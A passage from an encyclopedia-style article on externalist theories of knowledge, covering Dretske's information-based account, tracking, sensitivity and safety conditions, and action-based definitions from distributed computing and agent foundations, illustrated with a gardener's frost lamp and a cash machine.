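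A critic can reply that even when the signal carries the information, its rhythm is what causes the belief. If you had only dreamed that you and your friend agreed on a signal, the same rhythm would have produced the same belief without carrying that information. Dretske does not deny that physical properties are the causes, but his definition specifies which of them must be responsible for the belief to be knowledge. He thinks it is more useful to call information the cause when many physically different signals have the same result. For example, a driver can see that her fuel gauge is near empty from many angles and in many kinds of light. The patterns on her retina may have no simple physical property in common, but they all carry the information that she needs fuel.

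The definition also needs to restrict how the signal causes the belief. Imagine that you have forgotten the agreement. The rhythm of the knocks reminds you of a tune that your friend likes, and this gives you an irrational conviction that she is outside. The pattern carries the information that she has arrived and causes your belief, but most people would not call this knowledge. Some later versions of the theory therefore exclude "deviant" causal chains, although it is hard to say in general which chains are deviant.

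### What grounds the probabilities

A coincidence can also produce a perfect correlation. In one of Dretske's examples, all of Herman's children happen to have measles, so the frequency of measles among them is 100%. Dretske says that the fact that Alice is one of Herman's children still does not carry the information that she has measles, because being Herman's child does not give anyone measles. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals*, which examines the example, warns that we must be careful about which condition we base the probability on. If the condition already includes the fact that Alice has measles, the probability that she has it is 1, but this does not show whether Herman's children are likely to get measles.

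Dretske therefore requires a lawful regularity. A thermometer in your living room carries information about the temperature there because it would not show 72°F unless the room were at 72°F. It carries no information about your neighbor's living room, even if that room is also at 72°F. In his book, he says that by a probability of 1 he means a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when s is not F. Scarantino treats this as a second definition because it no longer includes k. This definition is not circular, but it is harder to satisfy because few everyday signals are tied to facts by strict laws. By 1988, Dretske required only that some condition, "lawful or otherwise", explain why the correlation persists.

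It is also unclear what kind of probability the definition needs. If probability is the frequency among actual cases, it can't distinguish a law from a coincidence, as Herman's family shows. If it is a physical tendency, it seems to run in the wrong direction. Frost has a tendency to light the lamp, but the definition requires the probability of frost given the light, and it is hard to make sense of a lit lamp's tendency to have had frost before it. If it is a degree of confidence, it can run in either direction, but it makes information depend on somebody's opinion. Dretske recognized that one person could then truly say that Sam knows something while another truly denied it. He also cited Barry Loewer's argument that no existing theory of probability would suit the definition.

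In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed to define information without probabilities. On their account, one fact carries the information that another holds if both are actual and

if the second fact did not hold, the first would not hold either.

They add that this must not be true merely because the second fact had to hold. The lamp's being on carries the information that there is frost if the lamp would have stayed off without frost. This definition needs neither k nor a law, and it allows for the possibility of a false alarm, as long as the lamp would in fact have stayed off.

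Without k, however, if the empty third shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4, it carries it for both Anna and Ben. Suppose Ben jumps to the conclusion that the peanut is there. The information has caused his belief, but he still doesn't seem to know. A defender can plausibly say that Anna knows because she had already received information from shells 1 and 2, but then a belief caused by the right information is no longer sufficient for knowledge.

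Cohen and Meskin claimed that their account explains the flow of information better, assumes less about what exists, and makes information objective. Demir (2008), in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities*, argues that none of these is a real advantage. Demir later raised a logical problem. If the claim that there is frost tonight *and* the Eiffel Tower is standing were false, the most likely reason would be that the night was mild, since a mild night departs much less from reality than a missing tower. The lamp would then be off, so by Cohen and Meskin's definition, the lit lamp carries the information that there is frost and the Eiffel Tower is standing. But it does not carry the information that the Eiffel Tower is standing, because the lamp would be on tonight with or without the tower.

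This seems a serious drawback, since anyone who receives the information that two things are so should also have received the information that each is so. Cohen and Meskin replied to their critics that every theory of information has drawbacks. Their own case against probabilities applies only if requiring a probability of 1 is too demanding. Scarantino keeps probabilities but drops the requirement that they reach 1.

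All these proposals concern the relation between signal and fact. Morris (1990), in *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information*, argues that no improvement to that relation will be enough. Morris finds Dretske's framework attractive but sees no way to make it an adequate account of knowledge without bringing back some theory of justification, which Dretske had hoped to avoid.

### Reliable beliefs without reasons

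Two well-known cases support the view that knowledge requires more than a reliable connection to the fact. In 1980, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or about whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is.

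BonJour argues that Norman doesn't know that the President is in New York. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it, so this belief is irrational and can't support his belief about the President. If he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant, it is hard to see why he goes on believing that the President is in New York, since from his point of view the idea simply came into his head. Someone who knew about Norman's power could see that he wasn't right by accident. But Norman can't see this, and BonJour thinks that facts Norman is unaware of can't make his belief rational.

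Perhaps we hesitate to credit a clairvoyant with knowledge because clairvoyance is strange. Keith Lehrer's 1990 case replaces it with a temperature sensor. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. Now he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is.

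Mr. Truetemp seems to meet Dretske's definition. The signal from the device carries the information that it is 104 degrees, and the properties of the signal that carry this information cause his belief. But Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea that his thoughts about it are reliable. In Lehrer's view, Truetemp has correct information, but knowing also requires some grasp that the information is correct. A better device would not answer this objection, since the current one already makes no mistakes.

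Externalists can reply by pointing to ordinary perception. A small child sees that there is a dog in the room without any idea of how reliable her eyes are. If Mr. Truetemp's ignorance of his device prevents him from knowing the temperature, the child's ignorance should prevent her from knowing about the dog. An adult has some evidence that her senses are reliable, such as years in which sight and touch have agreed. But she gathered this evidence with her senses, so she could never establish their reliability if she had to do so before knowing anything through them.

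Some externalists agree with Lehrer about the case but explain it differently. Normal adults know that people don't just find themselves with exact knowledge of the temperature, so Mr. Truetemp has a reason to distrust these thoughts, which he ignores. On this explanation, that reason prevents him from knowing, and the child, who has no such reason, can still know about the dog. But Dretske's definition has no condition about reasons for distrust, and adding one would bring in the subject's own perspective. The explanation also doesn't cover Norman if we accept BonJour's description, since Norman has no evidence against his power.

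The remaining option is to say that both men know but lack a responsible attitude to their beliefs. This preserves Dretske's definition, but many philosophers find the verdict hard to accept.

People's reaction to such cases may depend on what they have just read. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested this with a version of Lehrer's story in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain. Some participants first read about a chemist who learns from a leading journal that two cleaning products form a poisonous gas when mixed, which is a clear case of knowledge. Others first read about a man who has "special feelings" about coin tosses and is right half the time. Participants were less willing to say that the man with the rewired brain knows the temperature after reading about the chemist, and more willing after reading about the coin tosses. The experimenters concluded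 that philosophers should not rely on such intuitions as evidence. But Adrian Ziółkowski later repeated the study and did not find the effect, so it is uncertain whether the order of the stories matters. Even if it does, this mainly weakens arguments that rest on a reaction to the case. BonJour also argued that Norman cannot hold his belief rationally, and an externalist has to answer that argument regardless of the survey results.

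## Knowledge as belief that would change with the truth

In another group of theories, whether a person knows something depends on what she would have believed if the facts had been different. In the simplest version, a gardener who believes on a cold night that there is frost knows this only if she would not have believed it if the night had been mild. Philosophers call these *tracking* theories because they require a person's belief to follow the fact.

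### The thermometer

David Armstrong proposed an early version in 1973. When a reliable thermometer reads 70°F, the room is at 70°F, because a law of nature connects the two. Armstrong suggested that our senses work like instruments and that the beliefs they give us are like readings. Adams (2005), in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge*, reports his definition of knowledge that does not rest on inference. A person knows p in this way if and only if p is true and the person has some set of properties H such that

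anyone who has H and believes that p is right about p.

H might include good eyesight, for example. This is the only-when condition with the belief as the state, and a law of nature ensures that the belief occurs only when the fact holds.

H can include too much. Gary is a hypochondriac who always believes that he is about to die, and he has just developed a fatal illness that nobody has told him about. If H includes the illness, anyone who has H and believes that he is about to die is right. But Gary doesn't know that he is about to die. In another case, Ken mishears an insult and comes to believe that his brain contains a certain chemical, T. Nobody can think consciously without T, so anyone who believes that his brain contains T is right.

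Armstrong responded by requiring that the properties in H matter to the connection between belief and fact, that there be a real possibility of the situation happening again, and that the belief be a completely reliable sign of the fact. Adams is sympathetic to Armstrong's approach but finds these restrictions a patchwork, and points out that Ken's belief *is* a reliable sign of T. That seems right, and it matters for the only-when condition in general, because Ken's belief occurs only when it is true, as a matter of natural law, and is still not knowledge.

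### Conclusive reasons

Dretske applied a similar condition to a person's reason for a belief in 1971, ten years before his book on information. A reason R is *conclusive* for p if, in the circumstances, R would not be the case unless p were. A person knows p if p is true and she believes it on the basis of a conclusive reason, which can be just how something looks to her. The gullible man meets this condition because he would not have had that view from his window if there had been no elephants.

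Whether a reason is conclusive depends on what we hold fixed as "the circumstances". Ray Martin based an objection on this in 1975. Zack buys a ticket that pays if Gumshoe wins the first race or Tagalong wins the second. He misses both races, presents his ticket, receives a payout, and assumes that Gumshoe won. He is right, and Tagalong lost. If we hold fixed that Tagalong lost, Zack would not have been paid unless Gumshoe had won, so the payout looks like a conclusive reason to believe that Gumshoe won, even though Zack has no idea which horse won.

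According to Adams, this example led Dretske to abandon conclusive reasons and turn to information theory. Adams thinks Dretske gave up too easily, because the relevant circumstances are those in which Zack bought the ticket, before either race. Given those circumstances, the payout shows only that at least one of his horses won. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a view close to the conclusive-reasons approach, on which knowledge rests on reasons that would not obtain if the belief were false.

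### Nozick's four conditions

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who published his theory in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged version of that work, gives four conditions for a person S to know p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers now call condition 3 *sensitivity* and condition 4 *adherence*. Neither covers every possible situation. Condition 3 concerns only what would happen if p were false, and philosophers usually take this to mean the situations where p is false that are most like the actual one.

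Sensitivity explains why Smith, in Gettier's story, doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job, so if he had been carrying nine coins, his belief would have been false. He would still have held it, because he expected Jones to get the job and had counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. The man who looks at the stopped clock doesn't know the time for the same reason, since he would have read the same time from it an hour later.

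Conditions 1 and 2 already say that p is true and that S believes it, but adherence also covers slightly different situations in which p is still true. Nozick imagines a person floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain, giving him the belief that this is happening. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe this, so he passes condition 3. The fact even helps to cause his belief. But the scientists could just as well have given him some other belief, so it isn't true that if he were in the tank, he would believe it. He fails condition 4, and Nozick concludes that he doesn't know where he is. Ken's belief about chemical T seems to have the same defect. Without T he would believe nothing, but with T he could easily have heard the insult correctly and never thought about brain chemistry.

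Nozick also applies adherence to a case from Gilbert Harman. A country's newspapers correctly report that its dictator is dead, then falsely deny it. One man reads the first report but happens to miss the denials, which he would have believed like everybody else. Nozick holds that the man doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he could so easily have stopped believing it while it was still true.

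Together, the two conditions resemble the only-when condition and the detection condition, but they apply only to situations that might easily have arisen or that would have arisen if p were false.

### The grandmother

Nozick saw that condition 3 was too strong as it stood. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well to spare her worry. She would still have believed it, so her belief isn't sensitive. But surely she knows he is well, because she has just looked at him.

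Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method M by which the person forms the belief:

If p were not true and S used M to find out whether p, S would not believe, by M, that p.

Her method is looking. If her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would notice, so she knows that he is well.

The position of the method in this sentence matters. Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives* compares Nozick's version with one that mentions the method only at the end: if p were not true, S would not believe p by M. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, the family would keep him away, so she would not believe *by looking* that he was well. Her belief is therefore sensitive under the alternative version, despite her eyesight. Under Nozick's version it is not sensitive,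 which is the right result, because we have to imagine her looking at a sick grandson, and she would fail to notice that he was ill. So the method seems to belong in the "if" part of the condition, but putting it there makes another problem worse.

### The rubbish chute

In 1999, Ernest Sosa described a man called Ernie who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. Ernie knows that the chute has never failed, and he seems to know that the bag is in the basement. If it weren't there, it would presumably have caught on something on the way down. Ernie can't see inside the chute, so he would still believe that the bag had arrived, which means that his belief is not sensitive.

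Jonathan Vogel had raised the same difficulty in 1987. In Alspector-Kelly's telling, you leave a glass of lemonade on the patio for four hours in 95° heat, and you know that the ice cubes have melted. If they hadn't, it would be because somebody had put the glass in the fridge. You would remember leaving it outside, so you would still believe they had melted. A theory that denies you this knowledge excludes a great deal, because people reason this way whenever they draw a conclusion from past experience about something they haven't observed.

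Kelly Becker accepts the result and argues that Ernie knows only that the bag is *probably* in the basement. This is consistent, but it means that, strictly speaking, we don't know most of what we claim to know about things out of sight.

Other defenders deny that the belief is insensitive. They say that if the bag weren't in the basement, the most likely reason would be that Ernie never dropped it, perhaps because a sign said the chute was full. He then wouldn't believe that it had arrived. Zhao replies that seeing the bag go into the chute is part of Ernie's method. If we hold the method fixed in the "if" part, we have to imagine that he dropped the bag, and then only a blockage can keep it from the basement. If we don't hold it fixed there, the grandmother with bad eyesight counts as knowing. Zhao concludes that neither choice gives the right answer in both cases.

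Even if this defense works for Ernie, it makes knowledge depend on odd things. Suppose a shopper takes eleven brown eggs from a box and infers that the twelfth is brown. If the farm fills each box from a single breed of hen, the other eleven would have been white if the twelfth had been, so her belief is sensitive. If the farm packs all its eggs together and one in a million is white, the other eleven would still have been brown if the twelfth had been white, so her belief is insensitive. An externalist can accept that facts about the farm affect what the shopper knows, but it is hard to see why this one should, when her inference is about as good in either case.

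### Safety

Sosa concluded that sensitivity was the wrong condition and proposed *safety*:

If S believed that p, p would be true.

In practice, this means that p is true in all nearby situations in which S believes it. Most defenders now count only situations in which S forms the belief in the same way. Ernie's belief is safe because a blockage in such a good chute is a remote possibility. In all nearby situations in which he drops a bag and believes that it has arrived, he is right.

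Safety looks like sensitivity turned around:

Sensitivity: if not p, then S would not believe p.
Safety: if S believed p, then p.

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", but this equivalence can fail for statements about what *would* happen. In the chute example, Ernie's belief that the bag has arrived is safe but not sensitive. Sensitivity depends on the closest situations in which the bag is not in the basement, however far away they are, and in those the chute is blocked. Safety depends only on nearby situations in which Ernie believes that the bag has arrived, and the chute is not blocked in any of those.

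A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. If Gumshoe had lost and everything else had stayed the same, Tagalong would still have lost, and Zack would have received no money. His belief that Gumshoe won is therefore sensitive. But Gumshoe could easily have lost *and* Tagalong won, in which case Zack would have collected his payout and been wrong. So his belief is not safe. Adams denies that Zack tracks the truth, but he considers every close situation in which Gumshoe loses instead of only the closest, which makes sensitivity stricter. If sensitivity has to hold across a margin as wide as the range that safety covers, every sensitive belief is also safe.

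Alspector-Kelly describes safety as by far the most popular alternative to sensitivity. But if p could not easily have been false, any belief in p is safe, however the person arrived at it. Suppose I believe that I am not a brain in a vat because my astrologer told me so. There is no nearby situation in which I am one, so my belief is safe, but it is hard to accept that I know it from the astrologer. Defenders can answer that safety is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. They then need something else to explain what is wrong with trusting the astrologer.

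Lotteries are another difficulty for safety. Most philosophers agree that someone with a ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, even at enormous odds. Safety explains this well, since the ticket would win if the balls fell slightly differently. But Alspector-Kelly imagines a case in which one of the balls the ticket needs is stuck in the frame of the cage, and the cage is bolted to the floor. Winning is now a remote possibility, so the belief that the ticket will lose is safe. Yet the holder, who knows nothing about the stuck ball, still doesn't seem to know that the ticket will lose. Alspector-Kelly suggests the problem is that the holder has only statistical evidence, which would apply equally to every other ticket.

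### What the strict definition guarantees

The definition from situated automata and distributed computing is stronger than both sensitivity and safety. Let W be a set of possible situations, and suppose that throughout W a person is in a certain state only if p holds. Suppose also that she believes p only when she is in that state. Then there is no situation in W in which she believes p and p is false. It follows that

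- her belief is safe within W, because p holds in every situation in W in which she believes it, including the nearby ones;
- her belief is sensitive within W, because she doesn't believe p in any situation in W in which p is false, including the closest ones.

If p holds throughout W, no situation in W can test sensitivity, so she satisfies it trivially. Adherence does not follow, because the strict definition allows the state to be absent when p is true.

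A belief can be sensitive and safe without being knowledge by the strict definition. Suppose the gardener believes on a frosty night that there is frost because her lamp is on. Her belief is sensitive because the lamp would have been off on a mild night. It is safe because her son is away at school and nobody could easily have pressed the test button. But if W includes warm evenings in the school holidays when the boy turns on the lamp by pressing the button, she does not know by the strict definition that there is frost.

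This is because the strict definition treats every situation in W alike, while sensitivity and safety depend on which situations are close to the actual one. By those two standards, the gardener can know during term and stop knowing in the holidays, even though the lamp has not changed.

### Two thresholds

All this talk of closeness requires some way to say which situations are close. Sherrilyn Roush's theory of 2005 uses conditional probabilities instead. As Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, restates it, someone with a true belief that p knows p if

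P(S does not believe p | p is false) > s
P(S believes p | p is true) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how bad the person judging whether S knows p thinks it would be to believe p when it is false and to miss it when it is true. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing Roush's book *Tracking Truth*, reports that Roush sets both thresholds at 0.95.

We can apply this to the gardener's two lamps if she believes that there is frost exactly when the lamp is on.

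| | No belief in frost, given no frost | Belief in frost, given frost |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 80/80 = 1 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Lamp B | 79/80 ≈ 0.988 | 20/20 = 1 |

With both thresholds at 0.95, the gardener can know from lamp B that there is frost, but not from lamp A, which misses too many frosts. Under the only-when condition, the gardener can know from lamp A but not from lamp B. Someone who cares less about missed frosts could lower t to 0.85, and lamp A would pass. Someone who pays a lot for heating could raise s to 0.99, and lamp B would fail.

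Roush argues that a situation's probability captures what matters for knowledge better than its closeness to the actual situation does. Suppose you are looking at a tree. It is physically possible for a tiny cosmic ray to vaporize the tree, stop in its place, and look exactly like it. This situation differs very little from the actual one, much less than a situation in which landscapers dig up the tree and drive it away. But the ray doesn't threaten your knowledge that there is a tree, and Roush thinks this is because it is so improbable.

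Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities follow a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, so replacing one with the other produces a different theory. It is also unclear whose probabilities they are. On the standard definition, a conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability zero, and *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* points out that this is common in statistics. One example is the belief that a coin's chance of landing heads is not *exactly* one half. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that this belief is false is zero, so its sensitivity is undefined.

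Probabilities don't settle the case of the rubbish chute either, because the result depends on which occasions we count. If we count every occasion when no bag of Ernie's is in the basement, he easily passes the threshold for not believing falsely, since on most of them he hasn't dropped a bag and doesn't believe that he has. If we count only those on which he has dropped one, he fails completely, because he always believes that the bag has arrived. Roush also allows people to know what they infer from other things they know, as long as those things logically imply it. Zhao replies that this doesn't help Ernie, because even if he tracks the fact that every earlier bag arrived, this doesn't imply that the latest one did.

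Another weakness appears when the fact is rare. Suppose the gardener moves lamp B to a place where frost occurs on only one night in 1,000, and its error rates stay the same. Over 80,000 nights, the lamp will correctly signal all 80 frosts but also give 999 false alarms. If the gardener believes it every time, about 93% of her beliefs that there is frost will be false. But on each of the 80 frosty nights, she has a true belief and passes both thresholds, so by Roush's conditions she knows that there is frost.

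Dretske's definition avoids this result because it depends on the probability of frost given the light, rather than the probability of the light given frost. Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* explains as requiring a process that produces true beliefs on most occasions, also avoids it if we count only the nights when the lamp is on. Roush's conditions could exclude the lamp with a higher threshold. For the gardener to be right 95% of the time when the lamp is on, the lamp could give no more than about one false alarm in 19,000 mild nights, so s would have to rise to about 0.99995. The threshold would then have to depend on how rare frost is, as well as on how serious a mistake would be.

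## Knowledge as what lets action depend on a fact

A gardener can track the truth about frost without acting on it, because the tracking conditions concern only what she believes. On other accounts, which start from what she does or could do, knowledge lets a person or machine act one way when a fact holds and another way when it doesn't.

### The cash machine

Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay out only to customers whose accounts are in credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses to pay her. Moses (2016) points out in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that the bank's rule concerns only Alice's account, not what the machine knows. Even so, a machine that follows the rule has to refuse her, because it can't tell her account from an empty one.

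| Connection | Account | Machine's local state | May it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | In credit | The bank has confirmed credit | Yes |
| Working | Empty | The bank has denied credit | No |
| Down | In credit | No reply | No |
| Down | Empty | No reply | No |

Moses calls the general claim the *knowledge of preconditions* principle:

If a process performs an action only when p holds, then it knows p whenever it performs that action.

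"Knows" has its strict meaning here, so p must hold at every point in R where the process has the same local state. The theorem also assumes that the local state settles whether the process performs the action. Moses calls such actions *conscious*, although a logic gate can perform them. Moses (2019), in *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*, uses the plainer word *deterministic*. The proof takes four steps:

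1. Suppose the process performs the action at point x, and let y be any point where it has the same local state.
2. The local state settles whether it performs the action, so it also performs the action at y.
3. It performs the action only when p holds, so p holds at y.
4. This is true of every such y, so the process knows p at x.

The second step can fail without the assumption. Suppose the machine requests banknotes whenever a customer enters a valid code, and a clerk behind the wall releases them only after checking that the account is in credit. The machine then pays only customers who have credit, but it doesn't know that they have it, because its state is the same whether or not the clerk is about to release the notes. If we count the clerk as part of the machine, the theorem applies again, because the local state then includes what the clerk has found out. According to Moses, this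 version of the theorem doesn't cover networks without clocks, but variants do. A probabilistic version covers rules that tolerate some mistakes.

The principle also explains why the two generals would need common knowledge to attack. If neither general attacks unless the other does, each must know that the other is attacking. This knowledge is then also a precondition of the attack, so each must know that the other has it, and so on without end. Actions in a fixed order require fewer levels of knowledge. If a second machine prints a receipt only after the first has paid, it must know that the first machine knew the account was in credit, but no further levels are necessary.

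The theorem can't independently support the strict definition, because it follows from that definition. Someone who thinks knowing requires belief can accept every row of the table and still deny that the cash machine knows anything. Moses says the need for knowledge is "not due to our formalism". This is right about the constraint itself, since no machine can obey the bank's rule if it pays in a state compatible with an empty account. But describing this constraint as a need for *knowledge* depends on the definition.

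In one of Moses's later examples, Don bets on the racehorse Phar Lap only when it will win, so when he bets, he knows that it will win. Suppose that Don bets whenever he has dreamed about the horse, and that in every run in R the horse wins after such a dream. By the theorem he still knows, but most people would ask what connects his dreams with the races before agreeing that he does.

The theorem concerns actions that the process performs, but the definition of knowledge behind it doesn't require any action. Even so, an action could be made to depend on any fact the process knows. If a process knows p in a certain state, an engineer could make it ring a bell in that state and no other. The bell would ring only when p held, as long as adding the bell didn't change whether p held. This might be difficult in practice, for example if the machine has received the bank's answer in a code that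 it would need a year to break.

### Beliefs that guide action

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984) required a tie to the facts and a tie to action in his book *Inquiry*, though he was defining belief rather than knowledge. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, describes the two parts of the account as backward-looking and forward-looking:

- Looking backward, a person who believes p is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she is in only if p holds, and because p holds or because something that entails p holds.
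- Looking forward, the state disposes her to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true.

The backward-looking part is the only-when condition, restricted to optimal conditions, plus a causal requirement. A tree's rings meet it because, under optimal conditions, they indicate the tree's age. But the tree has no belief about its age, because the rings don't combine with desires to guide what it does.

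The forward-looking part isn't sufficient either. Suppose the gardener gets up at night and turns on the heater. She may believe that there is frost and want her seedlings to live, or she may believe that the night is warm and want them to wilt. Her action fits both explanations, and it would fit many other beliefs if we supposed she had different desires. Stalnaker answers that a belief gets its content from its causes. If frost is what produces her state under optimal conditions, the state is a belief that there is frost.

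When conditions are not optimal, the same state can occur without frost, and then the belief is false. We could try to define knowledge by also requiring that conditions actually be optimal. The belief would then be true, and it would exist because of the fact or something that entails it. This definition would resemble Dretske's theory, with optimal conditions in place of a probability of 1.

Stanley quotes a requirement from Barry Loewer that we must be able to specify the optimal conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. If "optimal" just means that people in those conditions believe only truths, the definition of belief is circular. A list of physical conditions, such as good light and healthy eyes, avoids the circle but works only for some beliefs, since good light doesn't help anyone form true beliefs about next year's prices.

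Stalnaker's account also doesn't require stored sentences. Two agents can share a belief even if their internal states have completely different forms, as long as the states distinguish the same possibilities. This puts him closer to Rosenschein than to McCarthy and Hayes.

Stalnaker requires only that the use be possible, because a disposition can exist without being exercised. After the gardener falls asleep, she still believes that there is frost. But a state with no connection to anything she could do would not be a belief.

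### Goals as information

Stalnaker's forward-looking part depends on desires, which a greenhouse heater presumably lacks. Rosenschein and Kaelbling found a way to give machines goals without adding anything to their theory of information. They assume one fixed overall goal N, which they call "Nirvana". A state x has p as a goal if x carries the information that p implies N:

G(x, p) if and only if K(x, p → N)

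Suppose N is that the seedlings are alive at dawn. On a frosty night, the machine's state may carry the information that the seedlings will live if the heater runs until dawn, meaning that the state occurs only when this is true. Running the heater until dawn is then one of the machine's goals. If the state also carries the information that closing a switch keeps the heater running until dawn, closing the switch is a goal too, because whatever implies a goal also implies N.

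On this definition, forgetting a fact can be the same thing as committing to a plan. Suppose a robot is hungry, and there is a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. One part of the robot carries all of this information and passes a signal to a second part, whose state would be the same whether or not there was an apple. We can equally well describe the second part as having lost the information that the robot could get food from the left drawer, or as having committed to the right drawer.

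A machine of this kind computes its current goals from its information and N, so an engineer can replace any rule that mentions the current goals with one that mentions only information. Rosenschein and Kaelbling keep goals because they make programs easier to write. In their example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and, if possible, not bother anyone. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't push it without hitting the wall, so it asks a person to move it, then goes back to pushing once the block is out of the corner. As with Ruler, a compiler works all this out in advance.

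A "goal" in this sense is anything sufficient for N, whether or not it is worth doing. Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that a contradiction always counts as a goal, since it implies everything, and they set such trivial cases aside, but less trivial ones remain. If the machine knows that the night is mild and that the seedlings will live whatever happens, running the heater is a goal and so is leaving it off. If it knows that the heater is broken and can't run, running it is also a goal, because a false statement implies anything. This definition is harmless for a designer who only wants the machine to reach N, but it isn't a good account of wanting.

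On this definition, a state can have a goal even if the system doesn't use that state and couldn't use it. For example, a state that occurs only when warmth would save the seedlings has warmth as a goal, even if the machine has no heater.

### Knowledge as freedom

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of agents, defines knowledge in *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018) entirely by how an agent could use it. Let E be the set of environments an agent might be in, and A the set of actions it can take. A *policy* is a function from E to A that gives an action for each environment. P is the set of policies the agent could follow. A fact is a function φ that gives each environment a value, such as "frost" or "mild".

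Suppose we pick a policy c(f) from P for each value f of the fact. We can combine these into a *conditional policy*, which in each environment e does whatever the policy for the value there would do:

p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

The agent knows the fact if P already contains every conditional policy we can form in this way. In mathematical terms, P is *closed* under making policies conditional on the fact.

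In the greenhouse, there are four policies:

| Policy | On a frosty night | On a mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Heat | Heat |
| Never | Don't heat | Don't heat |
| Match | Heat | Don't heat |
| Reverse | Don't heat | Heat |

A gardener without a thermometer can follow only Always or Never. To follow Always when there is frost and Never when there isn't, she would have to follow Match, which she can't do, so she doesn't know whether there is frost. If she buys a perfect frost lamp, she can follow all four policies. Following one of them when there is frost and another when there isn't always amounts to following one of the four, so she knows whether there is frost, even if she decides to heat every night anyway.

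John Wentworth reached a similar idea from economics in a comment on Alex Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). He suggested imagining an agent that chooses an action for every possible world. Ignorance constrains this choice, as a budget would, because an agent that can't tell two worlds apart must do the same thing in both. A medieval smith might want to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but if he can't distinguish two kinds, he has to treat them alike. The constraint goes away if somebody gives him a paper with different symbols for the different kinds of iron, and he can act on the symbols.

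Researchers on planning make the same assumption. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) says that an agent's choice of action can depend only on what it observes and remembers, even though the action's effects can depend on anything in the world.

If Wentworth's constraint is the only one on P, Garrabrant's definition agrees with the strict definition about who knows *whether* something is so. Suppose that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can't tell two environments apart when its local state is the same in both. There are two cases:

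- If the fact has the same value in all environments that the agent can't tell apart, then making a policy conditional on the fact never requires the agent to act differently in two of them. All the conditional policies are available, so the agent knows the fact.
- If the fact differs between two environments that the agent can't tell apart, then doing one thing for one value and something else for the other would require it to act differently in those two. That policy is not available, so the agent doesn't know the fact.

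Under these assumptions, a system can act on a fact exactly when it is in a state that settles whether the fact holds. This supports the strict definition better than Moses's theorem does, because Garrabrant's definition doesn't involve states.

However, the definition covers every value of the fact at once. A gardener with lamp A, which is never on without frost but stays off during some frosts, doesn't know whether there is frost, because there may be frost when the lamp is off. Garrabrant treats such cases as partial knowledge. The gardener knows a related fact whose value is "frost" when the lamp is on and "unknown" when it is off. With lamp B, she knows an approximation of the fact, which is wrong on a few nights.

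### Difficult cases for the definition

Garrabrant found that an agent with only one option knows everything. Suppose a heater is wired so that it can only follow Match. Making Match conditional on anything just gives Match again, so the heater knows whether there is frost and also who won the football. One reader suggested also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, some available policy act differently in some pair of environments with those values. This excludes a heater that is always on, but not one that follows Match. The Match heater runs on a frosty night after a win and stays off on a mild night after a loss, so it still counts as knowing who won. A better repair is to require that the agent could also take each of at least two actions regardless of the environment. The wired heater then doesn't qualify, although many people would say that it responds to frost as well as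 the gardener does.

An agent can also lose knowledge by making a promise. Suppose the gardener with the perfect lamp promises not to follow Reverse. She can still follow Always or Never, but she can't follow Always on mild nights and Never on frosty ones, because that combination is Reverse. Her remaining policies are therefore not closed, so she no longer knows whether there is frost, even though she can see the lamp as well as before. If she had instead promised never to heat on a mild night, she would be left with Never and Match, which are closed, and she would still know. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe an agent that has made a commitment as having fewer options than before. That seems a more natural description of the promise not to follow Reverse than a loss of knowledge.

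A gain in ability can have the same effect. For example, a lock's code might be a number from 1 to 4, and an agent might have time to work out either whether the code is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. This agent can do everything that an agent who knows only whether the code is odd can do, and more. But it can't follow a policy that depends first on whether the code is odd and then, if it is, on whether it is greater than 2. Its policies are therefore not closed, so by the definition it doesn't know whether the code is odd.

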